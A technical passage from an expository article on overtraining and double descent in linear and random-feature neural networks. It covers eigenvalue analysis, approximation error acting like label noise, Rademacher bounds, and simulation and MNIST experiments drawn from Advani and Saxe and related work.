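Training error, unlike test error, falls throughout training. The student's residual in each mode shrinks by the factor e^(−λt/τ), whether it comes from the teacher's rule or from noise. On average, each mode contributes in proportion to (λσ_w² + σ_ε²)e^(−2λt/τ). Below α = 1, training error goes to zero as the student memorises every label. Above α = 1, the student has too few weights to memorise them all, and the error levels off at σ_ε²(1 − 1/α). This is 0.1 at α = 2, a quarter of the late-time test error.

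Late in training, only the slowest mode still matters. If its eigenvalue is λ_min, an overparameterised student with a teacher variance of 1 needs a time of about

t ≈ (τ/2λ_min) log[(λ_min + 1/SNR)/δ]

to bring its training error down to the order of δ. The noise appears only inside the logarithm. At α = 1/2, where λ_min is 0.086, the student needs about 46τ to reach an error of the order of 0.0001 at an SNR of 5. Replacing all the labels with pure noise of the same total variance adds only about 8τ. Making the noise ten times as strong, whatever its level, never adds more than about 13τ.

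Advani and Saxe suggest that this may explain why large networks memorised scrambled labels almost as quickly as true ones in the 2017 experiments. The formula shows that quick memorisation needs no special mechanism, but those networks were not linear, so it is unclear whether they worked this way. Fast progress on the training data is therefore weak evidence that there is any rule to learn. Practitioners have to measure the error on held-out examples to find out when to stop training.

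### When test error falls a second time

Test error sometimes falls, rises and then falls again as a single network trains. This pattern is called epoch-wise double descent, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. Overtraining refers only to the rise in the middle, so stopping at the first minimum in held-out error may miss a lower one.

Advani and Saxe's linear student overtrains, but its test error does not fall a second time. Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, trace this to the assumption that noise affects all modes equally. Under that assumption, the slowest modes do the most harm, so late training cannot lower test error. They kept the same random inputs but added noise only to the modes with above-average eigenvalues. Test error then rose as the student fitted noise in the fast modes and fell again as it learned the clean, slow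 ones. This happened near α = 1 and only when the noise exceeded a threshold.

When inputs have different scales, noise need not be confined to fast modes. In *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, Heckel and Yilmaz (2020) give an example with two inputs that contribute equally to the label, although one varies much less than the other. Gradient descent learns the weight of the less variable input about 44 times more slowly. Each input contributes a U-shaped error curve over time, and because the two minima are far apart, the total error falls twice.

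In Advani and Saxe's model, a mode is weak only by chance in the training sample. New inputs vary as much along it as along any other direction, so a badly wrong weight there substantially raises test error. In Heckel and Yilmaz's model, the weak input is also weak in new data, so noise fitted there does no more harm than noise fitted in the strong input. Training long enough to learn the weak input can therefore improve generalisation.

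Heckel and Yilmaz removed the second fall by taking larger steps for the slow input, so that both minima came at the same time. This also lowered the minimum error. The best step sizes leave each weight's unlearned fraction at its ideal value when training stops, which equal steps cannot do with a single stopping time. Heckel and Yilmaz also applied the idea successfully to two image-recognition networks by adjusting the step sizes of whole layers, although the slow layers were at the end of one and the beginning of the other.

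In *Multi-Scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021) derived the error over time for a linear student with one fast and one slow group of features. Their equations reduce to Advani and Saxe's when all features have the same scale. They compared the theory with ResNet-18, an 18-layer image-recognition network, trained with 15% wrong labels. With little weight decay, test error fell, rose and fell again. With an intermediate amount, it still rose but did not fall a second time, because slow features need large weights. Strong weight decay also prevented overfitting of the fast features.

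Olmin and Lindsten (2024), in *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double Descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks*, found that with two trainable layers, learning speed depends both on how much the inputs vary and on how strongly the inputs and outputs vary together. Which factor dominates depends on the initial balance between the layers and on their step sizes. Borkar (2025), in *A Dynamic View of the Double Descent*, argues more generally that gradient descent with a fast and a slow time scale can produce double descent, and presents this as a plausible explanation.

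Nakkiran and colleagues, who reported the second fall in deep networks in 2019, proposed instead that longer training, like a larger network, increases the number of samples the network can fit. In their account, error peaks when this number passes the size of the training set. Some evidence supports this. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), convolutional networks trained with 20% wrong labels showed a second fall only when they were large enough to fit all the training data. But Heckel and Yilmaz found that underparameterised linear students can also show a second fall.

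Stephenson and Lee's experiments with ResNet-18 are harder to reconcile with the 2019 proposal. They saw no second fall in test error at any network width when fewer than 2.5% of the labels were wrong. At the standard width, with 2.5% to 5% of the labels wrong, test error was lowest at the end of training, so early stopping did harm. With 10% wrong, the first minimum was lower, so early stopping helped. They then replaced the final layer at each stage of training with an approximation to its fully trained weights. This removed the second fall, and test error was no higher than with ordinary training, although the network still went from fitting few samples to fitting them all.

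*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the final layer also contributes to overtraining. Chou and colleagues compared a network trained on partly wrong labels with a fresh linear classifier fitted to the activity of its last hidden layer. The fresh classifier was more accurate on clean labels, so the network's final layer was using the information it received poorly. While test accuracy was falling, the hidden activity also became less useful for separating the classes. When they removed the label noise, both problems disappeared, as did the second fall in test error. These measurements describe the rise in error better than the recovery, during which wrong labels increasingly dominated the final layer's updates.

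Deliberately wrong labels may not be the only cause of double descent. *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) describes networks that sorted simulated particle collisions into four classes. Test error fell twice when some classes were much more common than others, but not when all four were equally common. The suggested cause is again a difference in learning speed. But the unbalanced dataset had 7 million events and the balanced one had 800,000, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of balance.

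Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, argue that differences in learning speed cannot explain how a network predicts well while it still fits every wrong label. They trained networks with three, five and seven layers on small photographs, 30% of them wrongly labelled. All three eventually fitted the wrong labels about equally well, but only the seven-layer network showed a second fall in test error, starting after about 7,000 epochs. In that network, correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same class came to produce different activity in the deeper layers. They propose that this allows one part of the network to store the wrong labels without disturbing the rest, but they did not test the idea by removing either part. The five-layer network separated the two kinds of image about as strongly and showed no second fall, so separation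 alone cannot be the cause.

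## Why a wide random hidden layer resists overtraining

Enlarging a linear student also enlarges its task, so Advani and Saxe used students with a hidden layer, whose width they could vary without changing the task. They began by keeping the first layer at its random starting weights and training only the output weights. Researchers call this a random-feature model because each hidden unit computes a random feature of the input.

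### Frozen directions in the hidden layer

Let φₐ(x) be the output of hidden unit a for the input x. The student predicts

ŷ(x) = (1/√Nh) Σₐ wₐ φₐ(x).

The hidden outputs for a given sample never change during training, so they play the role that the inputs play for a linear student. If H is the table of φₐ(x)/√Nh for all units and all P samples, the output weights follow

τ dw/dt = (y − wH)Hᵀ.

This is the linear student's equation with H in place of X. The modes are now the eigenvectors of the hidden-layer covariance HHᵀ, and the weight along each mode approaches its final value at rate λ/τ, as before.

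HHᵀ has Nh eigenvalues, but with P samples, at most P of them are nonzero. When Nh exceeds P, training therefore cannot change the weights along at least Nh − P directions. With 300 samples, a student with 3,000 hidden units can change its weights in only 300 independent directions, the same number as a student with 300 units.

The wider student overtrains less because its active directions have different eigenvalues from the narrower student's. The frozen subspace alone doesn't explain the effect, since both students have 300 active directions and can fit all 300 labels, yet the narrower one is at the peak in generalisation error.

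### The growing eigengap

Suppose the hidden outputs were independent random numbers with a variance of 1. The eigenvalues would then follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, and the smallest nonzero one in a student with more units than samples would be close to

λ_min = (1 − √(P/Nh))².

Each of the P training samples produces a list of Nh hidden outputs, one per hidden unit. When Nh is much larger than P, these lists are nearly perpendicular to each other, as long lists of independent random numbers are, so the student network can fit one label with small weights that barely change its other predictions. When Nh is close to P, some combination of the lists almost cancels out, and fitting the noise in the labels along it takes very large weights. The smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of dot products between the lists, divided by Nh, measures how nearly they cancel. It is zero at Nh = P,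 about 0.09 at Nh = 2P and 0.47 at Nh = 10P, and it approaches 1 as the width grows.

As in the linear model, fitted noise then adds σ_ε²P/(Nh − P) to the late-time error. This term is only a ninth of the noise variance at Nh = 10P. A wider layer also trains faster, since its slowest mode takes about 12τ at Nh = 2P but only 2τ at Nh = 10P.

The Marchenko–Pastur law is rigorous only for covariance matrices of independent, identically distributed data, as Huang and Deng point out, and hidden outputs are not independent because all the units receive the same inputs. Advani and Saxe therefore computed the eigenvalues of random ReLU layers with 100 inputs and 1,000 samples. With 500 hidden units, there was a gap between zero and the smallest eigenvalue. With 1,000, the gap closed and eigenvalues became more common towards zero. With 2,000, half of the eigenvalues were zero and a gap separated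 them from the rest. The small eigenvalues roughly followed a rescaled Marchenko–Pastur distribution in all three cases, but about 100 others, matching the number of inputs, formed a separate cluster at larger values.

*Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents* (Bodin and Macris, 2021) uses a principle in its calculations that explains this shape. In very large networks, a hidden unit's output affects the error as if it were a weighted sum of the inputs plus an independent random number. For a ReLU unit with its average output subtracted, the weighted sum has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the random number has one of about 0.3, so the sum accounts for 73% of the variance. Across all the units, the weighted sums span only as many directions as there are inputs, and they produce the cluster of large eigenvalues. The random numbers produce the Marchenko–Pastur bulk, whose lower edge determines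 how much the student overtrains.

### Approximation error acts like label noise

A student with random hidden units usually can't reproduce its teacher exactly. In the journal version, Advani and Saxe split the late-time error into three parts to account for this. Let w* be the output weights with the lowest possible test error for a given hidden layer, and let e be the row of misses that w* would still make on the training samples. A student that starts from zero weights ends training with

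ŵ = w*Π + eHᵀ(HHᵀ)†,

where Π keeps only the part of w* that lies in active directions and † denotes the pseudo-inverse.

The approximation error is the test error of w* itself, which is large if the student is too small for the teacher's rule. The null-space error arises because the student lacks the part of w* that lies in frozen directions, and it is zero until Nh exceeds P. The overfitting error comes from the last term in the formula. Training changes the student's weights to remove misses that even the best weights would make, and small eigenvalues amplify these changes. Squaring the difference between ŵ and w* also produces a cross term, which averages to zero if the misses behave like independent noise.

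In this formula, the misses e appear where label noise appeared in the linear model. Part of e may be real label noise, and the rest is the part of the teacher's rule that the student can't represent. Although this remainder is a function of the input, it is uncorrelated with every hidden unit's output, so the student can't learn it from its features. A student with P hidden units still fits it on the training samples, but this requires very large weights. Test error can therefore peak at Nh = P even when the labels contain no noise.

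Mei and Montanari (2019) demonstrated this equivalence in *The generalization error of random features regression*, using three teachers, 100 inputs and 300 samples. One teacher's labels were the first input, x₁, plus random noise with a variance of 0.5. The other two replaced the noise with a nonlinear term of the same variance, (x₁² − 1)/2 for one and x₁x₂/√2 for the other. The curves of test error against width were almost the same for all three.

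### Three experiments with 50 samples

Advani and Saxe tested the decomposition on a teacher with 20 hidden units and students trained on 50 samples. With noiseless labels and results averaged over 500 trials, the overfitting error had a large peak at 50 hidden units. The sum of approximation and null-space error fell until the student reached about 50 units, then levelled off because the student could not use the directions that further units added. Test error kept falling beyond that point because the eigengap kept widening. Unlike in linear students, it did not climb back towards the error of always predicting zero, because the teacher stayed the same size.

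Advani and Saxe also replaced the teacher's labels with ones generated from the active part of w* plus random noise whose variance equalled the sum of the approximation and null-space errors. The test errors agreed well with those from the original labels, which is good evidence that the unlearnable part of the rule acts like noise, at least for this teacher.

In the experiment with noisy labels, Advani and Saxe compared students with 10 and 200 hidden units. The noise raised the approximation error of both, since no network can predict it, and made the wider student's better fit to the teacher matter less. The wider student also had the larger overfitting error. In the idealised formulas, fitted noise likewise adds 10/40, or 25%, of the noise variance for the small student and 50/150, or 33%, for the large one. After long training, a wide student therefore beats a small one only if its advantage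 in approximating the teacher exceeds its extra overfitting error.

In tests with noiseless labels, large initial weights harmed the 200-unit student network but not the 10-unit one. Training does not change the weights along frozen directions, so large initial weights there add to the null-space error. The 200-unit network has 150 such directions and the 10-unit network has none.

### Rademacher complexity

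Statistical learning theory offers bounds on how much worse a network can do on new examples than on its training data. Many of them rely on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of networks can fit random labels. Suppose the outputs and labels are +1 or −1. Replace the labels of the P samples with coin flips σ₁, …, σ_P, and pick the network h in the class that agrees with them best. The complexity is the average agreement,

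R = ⟨max_h (1/P) Σ σ_μ h(x_μ)⟩.

A single fixed classifier matches half of the coin flips on average, so its R is 0. A class that can match every possible sequence has an R of 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new examples that a network misclassifies exceeds its share of training errors by at most

2R + √(log(1/δ)/(2P)).

Once the number of hidden units, Nh, reaches the number of training samples, P, the student has enough output weights to match any labels. Its Rademacher complexity, R, is then about 1, so the bound allows a generalisation gap of 2, although the gap can never exceed 1. The bound also fails to rank networks by how much they overtrain. A wider student can compute any function a narrower one can by setting the extra output weights to zero, so R never falls as width grows, but in the simulations overtraining shrinks once Nh exceeds P.

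The mismatch arises because R counts every network in the class, including those that gradient descent would never reach. Advani and Saxe started from a known bound that takes the size of the weights into account,

R ≤ B₁B₂C √(Nh/P),

where C is the length of the longest input vector, B₁ is the length of the largest vector of first-layer weights into any hidden unit, and B₂ limits the length of the output weight vector. Starting from zero, the output weights grow throughout training, so both early stopping and weight decay keep B₂ small. Even without them, the final weight in a mode is z̃/λ, where z̃ measures how strongly the labels vary together with that mode, and frozen modes contribute nothing. Bounding every active weight by the largest |z̃| divided by the smallest nonzero eigenvalue gives

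R ≤ B₁C · (max|z̃|/λ_min) · √(min(P, Nh)/P).

When Nh exceeds P, the square root stays at 1 while λ_min rises. With the idealised eigenvalues, the bound falls by a factor of more than five between Nh = 2P and Nh = 10P if the other quantities stay the same, so it changes with width in the right direction.

However, the bound on the gap is useless for every student wider than P. With labels of ±1 and P active modes, the squares of the labels' components along the modes add up to P, so at least one component has magnitude 1 or more. Each z̃ is √λ times the corresponding component, so max|z̃| is at least √λ_min. A ReLU unit's output never exceeds its total input, so B₁C is also at least √λ_min. Multiplying these two lower bounds shows that the right-hand side is at least 1, the complexity of a class that can fit anything. The bound on the gap is therefore at least 2 at any such width, however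 large the eigengap.

The bound is loose partly because it combines the largest z̃ with the smallest λ, even if they belong to different modes. If the labels mostly follow strong modes, the real weights are much smaller than this combination implies. The argument also has a logical gap, because the standard theorem requires a class of networks chosen before anyone sees the samples, whereas B₂ depends on the samples and their labels. Advani and Saxe called the argument a sketch, and it works better as an explanation of the trend than as a guarantee.

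In *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculated the values around which the length of the weight vector settles in linear and random-feature models, rather than relying on such worst-case estimates. They then related the expected test error to that length. They argue that the number of parameters is an inaccurate measure of a model's capacity.

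### What the exact theory confirms

Advani and Saxe relied on simulations for nonlinear students because they considered an analytical solution too difficult. Mei and Montanari derived one for the late-time error. They let the numbers of inputs, hidden units and samples grow in fixed proportions, and their teacher is linear apart from an optional random nonlinear part.

For a linear teacher and fewer hidden units than samples, their result simplifies to

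(A + σ_ε²) · P/(P − Nh),

where A is the approximation error and the noise in new labels is included. This is the linear student's late-time error with A added to the noise variance. In this setting, approximation error acts exactly like label noise.

The table shows test errors calculated from their formulas for ReLU units, three samples per input and a linear teacher whose output has a variance of 1.

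| Hidden units per sample | Noiseless labels | SNR of 5 | SNR of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always predicts zero) | 1.00 | 1.20 | 6.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 1.10 | 6.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.02 | 10.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.63 | 3.63 | 51.6 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| 1.1 | 1.48 | 3.74 | 58.1 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 11.8 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 7.21 |
| No limit | 0.03 | 0.29 | 6.64 |

The peak appears even without label noise, as the decomposition predicts. With noiseless labels or an SNR of 5, very wide students do better than any student with fewer units than samples. At an SNR of 0.2, every student in the table does worse than one that always predicts zero, and the smallest comes closest to matching it. This agrees with Advani and Saxe's finding that the noise level determines whether large or small students generalise better after long training.

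Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, found the same dependence on noise for students whose features are randomly chosen waves. Error again diverges when parameters equal samples, with or without noise. With no noise and 80% as many samples as available waves, the best underparameterised student has an error of 0.8 and the best overparameterised one has an error of 0.2, where 1 is the error of learning nothing. When the noise is stronger than the signal, learning nothing is best.

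In Mei and Montanari's exact theory, fitting noise still adds error in an infinitely wide student, equal to about 32% of the noise variance in the last row of the table. This error would vanish if hidden outputs were independent, as the idealised picture assumes. The infinitely wide student has the same error as a plain linear student with weight decay of strength γ = 0.36. Mei and Montanari call this self-induced regularisation. The random part of the hidden outputs raises the eigenvalue of every combination of samples by about the same amount, much as a penalty on large weights would.

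The best weight decay for a linear student is γ = 1/SNR, so the regularisation built into a very wide student is exactly right at an SNR of about 2.75. Mei and Montanari proved that above a critical SNR, any added weight decay makes an extremely wide student worse, and for ReLU units their formula also puts this critical SNR at about 2.75. At an SNR of 5, width alone provides almost all the regularisation the student needs, since the infinitely wide student has an error of 0.292 after unlimited training, compared with 0.287 for a linear student with the best possible weight decay.

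In the proportions that Mei and Montanari studied, however, the student learns only the linear part of its teacher, no matter how many units it has per sample. The rest of the teacher acts as noise and sets a floor on the error. Advani and Saxe's main simulations are not in this regime. They used 15 inputs and 300 samples. The samples outnumbered the 120 squares and pairwise products of the inputs, so the students could also learn some of the teacher's curvature. *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) cites newer exact results for random-feature models that can learn more than linear functions. It also cites convolutional networks as an exception to the rule that wider is better. These networks reuse the same weights across an image and can reach their lowest error at a finite width.

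Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for test error with arbitrary teachers in *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*. They assumed that the features affect the error as Gaussian variables would, and the formulas closely matched experiments on real data. With the best weight decay, test error always falls as hidden units or samples increase, so the peak disappears and infinite width is best.

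Their theory also makes the role of the frozen subspace more precise. They assign each mode of the task a learnability between 0 and 1, which measures how much of the mode's signal the student captures. The learnabilities add up to at most the smaller of P and Nh, and to exactly that number without weight decay. With 300 samples, the total is therefore at most 300 whether the student has 300 hidden units or 3,000. The extra units can't raise this limit, but they do change how the total is divided among the modes.

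Simon and colleagues also showed that stopping before the student has fitted its training data can be a mistake. For a class of tasks whose signal and eigenvalues fall off as power laws, test error is close to its minimum only if training error is far below test error. Standard image-recognition datasets met this condition with features based on convolutional networks. The condition can't hold for every task, since fitting purely random labels only does harm.

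Bodin and Macris extended the exact theory to the whole of training, under assumptions that they checked by simulation but did not prove. Near Nh = P, test error dips before the peak develops, which confirms that early stopping helps there. In students much wider than P, test error fell in two steps, the second long after training error had stopped changing. These students had large initial weights and very slight weight decay. The equations suggest that the second fall occurred because weight decay alone acts on the weights in the frozen directions, shrinking them extremely slowly. This improves predictions on new inputs without changing those on the training samples.

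## The overtraining peak in simulated networks and on handwritten digits

The exact theory of random hidden layers assumes very many inputs and an untrained first layer. Advani and Saxe simulated small networks with few inputs, and trained both layers in some of them. These simulations test whether the peak also appears under conditions for which no one has derived it.

### Students with a fixed first layer

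The teacher had 15 inputs and 30 hidden ReLU units. Its labels were much noisier than in the linear simulations, with an SNR of 1 instead of 5. Each student trained on 300 samples and had between 1 and 16,326 hidden units. Advani and Saxe drew the students' first-layer weights from the same distribution as the teacher's and trained only the output weights, which started near zero. They averaged the errors at each width over 50 random seeds.

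Overtraining was worst near 300 hidden units, where the student has as many trainable weights as there are training samples. The test error kept climbing there, as it does in the linear model at α = 1.

When training stopped at the best time, test error fell as the students got wider. It was lowest for the widest student, which had 54 hidden units per sample and 544 per hidden unit in the teacher. (Both versions of the paper give the second figure as 344, but the student had 16,326 hidden units and the teacher had 30, which makes 544.) But Advani and Saxe used the test error itself to choose when to stop, and practitioners can only estimate that error.

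After long training, the best student had about 60 hidden units. In the idealised formulas, fitted noise adds 25% of the noise variance to the error at 60 units and 100% at 150. A student with 60 units can therefore learn much of the teacher's rule while fitting relatively little noise. The widest students ended with a finite error, but it was higher than that of the 60-unit student.

### Students with both layers trained

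Advani and Saxe then repeated the simulation with both layers trained, so the number of trainable weights equalled the number of samples at about 19 hidden units. The overtraining peak was close to this width, which was also where long training first brought the training error to zero.

| | First layer fixed | Both layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable weights per hidden unit | 1 | 16 |
| Hidden units when weights equal samples | 300 | about 19 |
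| Best width after long training | about 60 | about 5 |
| Trainable weights at that width | about 60 | about 80 |
| A very wide student that did well with early stopping | 16,326 units | 34,430 units |
| Trainable weights per sample in that student | 54 | 1,836 |

The peak moved from 300 units to about 19 while the teacher and the number of samples stayed the same. This is good evidence that, for this task, its position depends on the number of trainable weights rather than on width. The best network sizes after long training are also similar when measured in weights, at about 60 and 80, but that may be a coincidence, since both values are approximate and come from a single SNR.

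The two simulations differ at the peak. When both layers were trained, the test error there seemed to level off instead of diverging, though at a value far above the error at other widths. Advani and Saxe gave this as an example of why the linear analysis can hold only approximately for such networks. However, no simulation can demonstrate an infinite limit. Training lasted 75,000 to 150,000 epochs, and any particular student with a fixed first layer would eventually reach a finite error too.

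### Noise decides which size wins

Advani and Saxe also ran the fixed-layer simulation at SNRs of 0.01 and 10. At 0.01 the labels were almost pure noise, yet every student with more than 300 units could fit them exactly. After long training, small students had the lowest test error. Wide students did not predict well even when training stopped at the best time, because there was hardly any rule to learn.

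At an SNR of 10, the student with 16,326 units had the lowest test error, even without early stopping. Its error was close to that of a perfect copy of the teacher, and early stopping barely reduced it.

A student with about 60 units generalised best at an SNR of 1, so for this task large students must begin to outperform small ones at an SNR somewhere between 1 and 10. Overtraining grew roughly in proportion to 1/SNR, as the linear formula predicts. Cutting the noise tenfold therefore cuts the error from fitting it about tenfold, while the wide student still approximates the teacher better.

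The crossover depends on the task. For a linear teacher with three samples per input and an SNR of 1, Mei and Montanari's formulas give an extremely wide student an error of 1.35. No student with fewer units than samples gets much below 2, the error of always predicting zero. Small students do better on Advani and Saxe's task, probably because it has so few inputs. Their 60-unit student has four hidden units per input, which would exceed the three samples per input in Mei and Montanari's example.

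### Memorising random labels

Advani and Saxe used the contrast between the two noise levels to explain earlier experiments with scrambled labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. One network had a single hidden layer of 512 units and 1.2 million weights, about 24 per training image. After training on random labels, it reproduced the labels of 99.3% of the training images but classified only 10.6% of new images correctly, about as many as by guessing. After training on the true labels, it classified every training image and 50.5% of new ones correctly. Adding weight decay changed that 50.5% by only 0.1 percentage points.

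Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer can fit any labels for P samples with d inputs using only 2P + d weights. For 300 samples and 15 inputs, that is 615 weights. In their construction, all hidden units compute the same weighted sum of the inputs, but each has a different threshold. After sorting the samples by this sum, one can set the output weights in turn, each to match the next sample's label.

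Advani and Saxe's widest student likewise memorised labels that were nearly pure noise, but predicted well when a strong rule generated the labels. They reproduced the puzzle with only one trained layer, so it doesn't depend on anything specific to deep networks. Zhang and colleagues' intermediate cases are consistent with this. As they randomised a larger share of the labels, the error on new images rose steadily towards the 90% expected from guessing, while the networks still fitted every training label.

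*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that these experiments exclude the idea that the networks can effectively learn only a simple class of functions. If that were true, training on random labels would leave a high training error, but it leaves almost none. For the same reason, the frozen subspace cannot be the whole explanation. Advani and Saxe's account also depends on a strong rule, small initial weights and a large eigengap.

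Even with these, the ratio of parameters to samples doesn't predict how well a given network will do. Inception, a convolutional network with about 33 weights per training image, also memorised the random labels. Trained on the true labels without weight decay or altered copies of the images, it classified 85.8% of new images correctly, 35 percentage points more than the network with one hidden layer. Both networks had the same data and similar parameter-to-sample ratios, so most of the difference must come from their structure.

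### When the second descent goes below the first minimum

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018), the paper that named double descent, the second descent typically goes below the first minimum. In Advani and Saxe's simulation at an SNR of 1, it did not, mostly because of the noise in the labels.

Belkin and colleagues obtained their clearest curves from students with a fixed random first layer and the smallest output weights that fit the data. They trained these students on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. Test error peaked at 10,000 random features, where the student could not classify new digits at all. Beyond the peak, the error fell below that of the best narrow student, and an infinitely wide student did better still. Other image collections, speech and text gave similar curves.

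The length of the weight vector also peaked at 10,000 features. Belkin and colleagues illustrated why this matters by fitting ten points on a graph with random ReLU units. The rescaled length of the weight vector was about 695 with 40 units and about 159 with 4,000, and the wider student's curve was visibly smoother. They argue that wide students predict well because smooth functions suit many real problems. Advani and Saxe's eigengap also explains the smaller weights. Smoothness adds a reason why the resulting function might be close to the truth, though neither helps much when the labels are mostly noise.

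MNIST has few wrong labels, so Belkin and colleagues' main experiments resemble the simulation at an SNR of 10, where the widest student also performed best after long training. They also cite evidence, though, that very flexible models can fit heavily corrupted labels and still classify well. The choice of error measure may explain part of the remaining difference. Advani and Saxe used squared error, which can be large for a noisy fit even when it puts most examples in the right class.

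Even with clean labels, large initial weights can spoil the second descent. *Understanding the double descent curve in Machine Learning* (2022) shows this with random ReLU units and 3,000 MNIST images. In the standard version, the student takes the solution closest to zero weights, and double descent appears. The paper then pulls the solution towards a random point at a distance R from zero instead. As R increases, wide students do worse, and the curve gets closer to the textbook curve, where test error keeps rising once a model is too large. Gradient descent on the output weights ends at the solution closest to its starting point, so R has the same effect as the size of the initial weights.

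The student must also be wide enough to get well away from the peak, as Mei and Montanari's theory confirms even for noiseless labels.

Belkin and colleagues' comparison is less controlled for networks in which both layers learn. They used 4,000 MNIST images, and the peak lay near 50 hidden units, or about 40,000 weights. Below the peak, they started each network from the trained weights of a smaller one, so that training error would fall steadily with size. Above it, they started every network from random weights, so those networks did not benefit from earlier training runs. When they started all networks from random weights as a check, the results varied much more, but double descent was still clearly visible. This check is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for any exact comparison between its two minima.

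### Sevens and nines

Advani and Saxe tested their findings on MNIST by training networks to distinguish 7s from 9s. They used 1,024 images of 784 pixels each, with labels of +1 and −1 and squared error as before. They kept the first layer fixed in one set of networks and trained both layers in the other.

Overtraining was again worst in networks of intermediate size, and larger networks did better overall. With early stopping, increasing the size did not cause overfitting. When both layers learned, the largest network also performed best at the end of training. Advani and Saxe took this as support for their practical advice that larger networks generalise no worse when there is little noise and the initial weights are small.

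The experiment on handwritten digits is weaker evidence than the simulations, for reasons that Advani and Saxe partly acknowledge. Limited computing power restricted training to 5,000 epochs, at most a fifteenth as many as in the simulations, so the peaks were less pronounced. The short training also weakens the claim about late-time error, because stopping so early may have prevented some overtraining.

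The largest network had only 1,740 hidden units, or 1.7 per training image, which is not far past the peak when the first layer is fixed. By the idealised formula, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue at this width would be about 0.05, compared with 0.47 at ten units per image. These networks therefore could not show how far the second descent goes. When both layers learn, a network with two hidden units already has more weights than there are training images, so the position of the peak needs a different explanation from the one that worked in the simulations.

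### Recent replications

Later experiments with random ReLU units confirm the position of the peak. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) reports one such experiment with 512 samples, 20% label noise and between 16 and 4,096 units, using 40 training sets at each width. Test error peaked near 512 units, and a small ridge penalty removed the peak.

Results vary more when both layers of the network learn. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos (2026), in *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products*, trained networks with 2 to 10,000 hidden units on between 100 and 60,000 MNIST images. They saw only the second descent. Test error fell steadily with width for every size of training set, and larger training sets gave lower errors. They argue that ten or fewer units were already enough to fit the training data, so the first descent and the peak lay outside the range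 they could observe.

This is plausible for 100 images but surprising for 60,000, since a network with ten hidden units has only about 8,000 weights. The training procedure may also have hidden a peak. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos stopped training once a network made no errors on the training images, which can happen long before it has fitted the labels as closely as possible. Belkin and colleagues had warned that early stopping makes the peak hard to see. They also noted that the peak is narrow, so an experimenter who tries only a few widths can miss it and conclude that larger networks are simply better.

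Kim, Sun and Liang (2026), in *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions*, repeated the experiment with 4,000 MNIST images. Test error fell for the second time between 50 and 1,000 hidden units, then rose again in wider networks. This last rise depended on the step size. With 5,000 units and a step size of 0.001, the test loss was 0.523 after 4,000 epochs and 0.497 after 100,000. With a step size of 0.01, it was 0.048 after 4,000 epochs. The training loss was zero to three decimal places in every case.

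Kim and colleagues suggest that the networks with the smaller steps had not trained for long enough. But 100,000 steps of 0.001 add up to 100, while 4,000 steps of 0.01 add up to only 40, so if the runs differed in nothing else, the larger steps must have led to a different solution. Advani and Saxe's theory assumes very small steps, so it cannot describe this effect.

Kim and colleagues also trained networks with a fixed random first layer and 4,000 to 8,000 hidden units. The networks fitted the training data but had very large test errors, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the lack of useful learned features. Advani and Saxe's analysis suggests two other causes. First, the smallest of these networks had as many hidden units as there were training images, which is where the peak lies for squared error. Second, the output weights started at random values with a standard deviation of 0.1.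 Summed over thousands of units, such weights probably produce initial outputs several times larger than the labels, and training cannot remove the part of the weights that lies in the frozen subspace. Belkin and colleagues avoided this second problem in their random ReLU students by using the smallest possible weights, and beyond the peak these networks classified MNIST digits well.

Peaks also occur without label noise when the first layer learns. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks whose hidden units square their weighted sums. In its simulations of gradient descent, double descent appeared with noiseless labels and became stronger when the labels were noisy. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which a larger share of wrong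 labels also produced a higher peak. The theory of quadratic networks predicts where the peak occurs when weight decay is extremely weak, but not yet exactly when double descent will occur.

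## Which parameters count, and where the peak lies

For a linear student, the peak lies exactly where the number of weights equals the number of samples. The peak is harder to locate for a network with hidden units, because different reasonable ways of counting its weights can place the peak at very different widths.

### Three ways to count

When Advani and Saxe trained both layers in their simulations, each of the student's hidden units had 16 trainable weights but only 15 independent ways to change the predictions. The difference comes from a scaling symmetry in ReLU units. Doubling all the weights into a unit doubles its output, so halving its output weight at the same time leaves every prediction unchanged. The table compares three ways of counting parameters, both for the simulated students and for the networks trained to distinguish handwritten 7s from 9s.

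| Weights counted | Per unit, 15 inputs | Units that match 300 samples | Per unit, 784 inputs | Units that match 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output weights only | 1 | 300 | 1 | 1,024 |
| All weights | 16 | 19 | 785 | 1.3 |
| All weights, less one per unit for scaling | 15 | 20 | 784 | 1.3 |

Overtraining peaked near 19 units in the simulations with both layers trained, which rules out the first count but doesn't distinguish between the other two.

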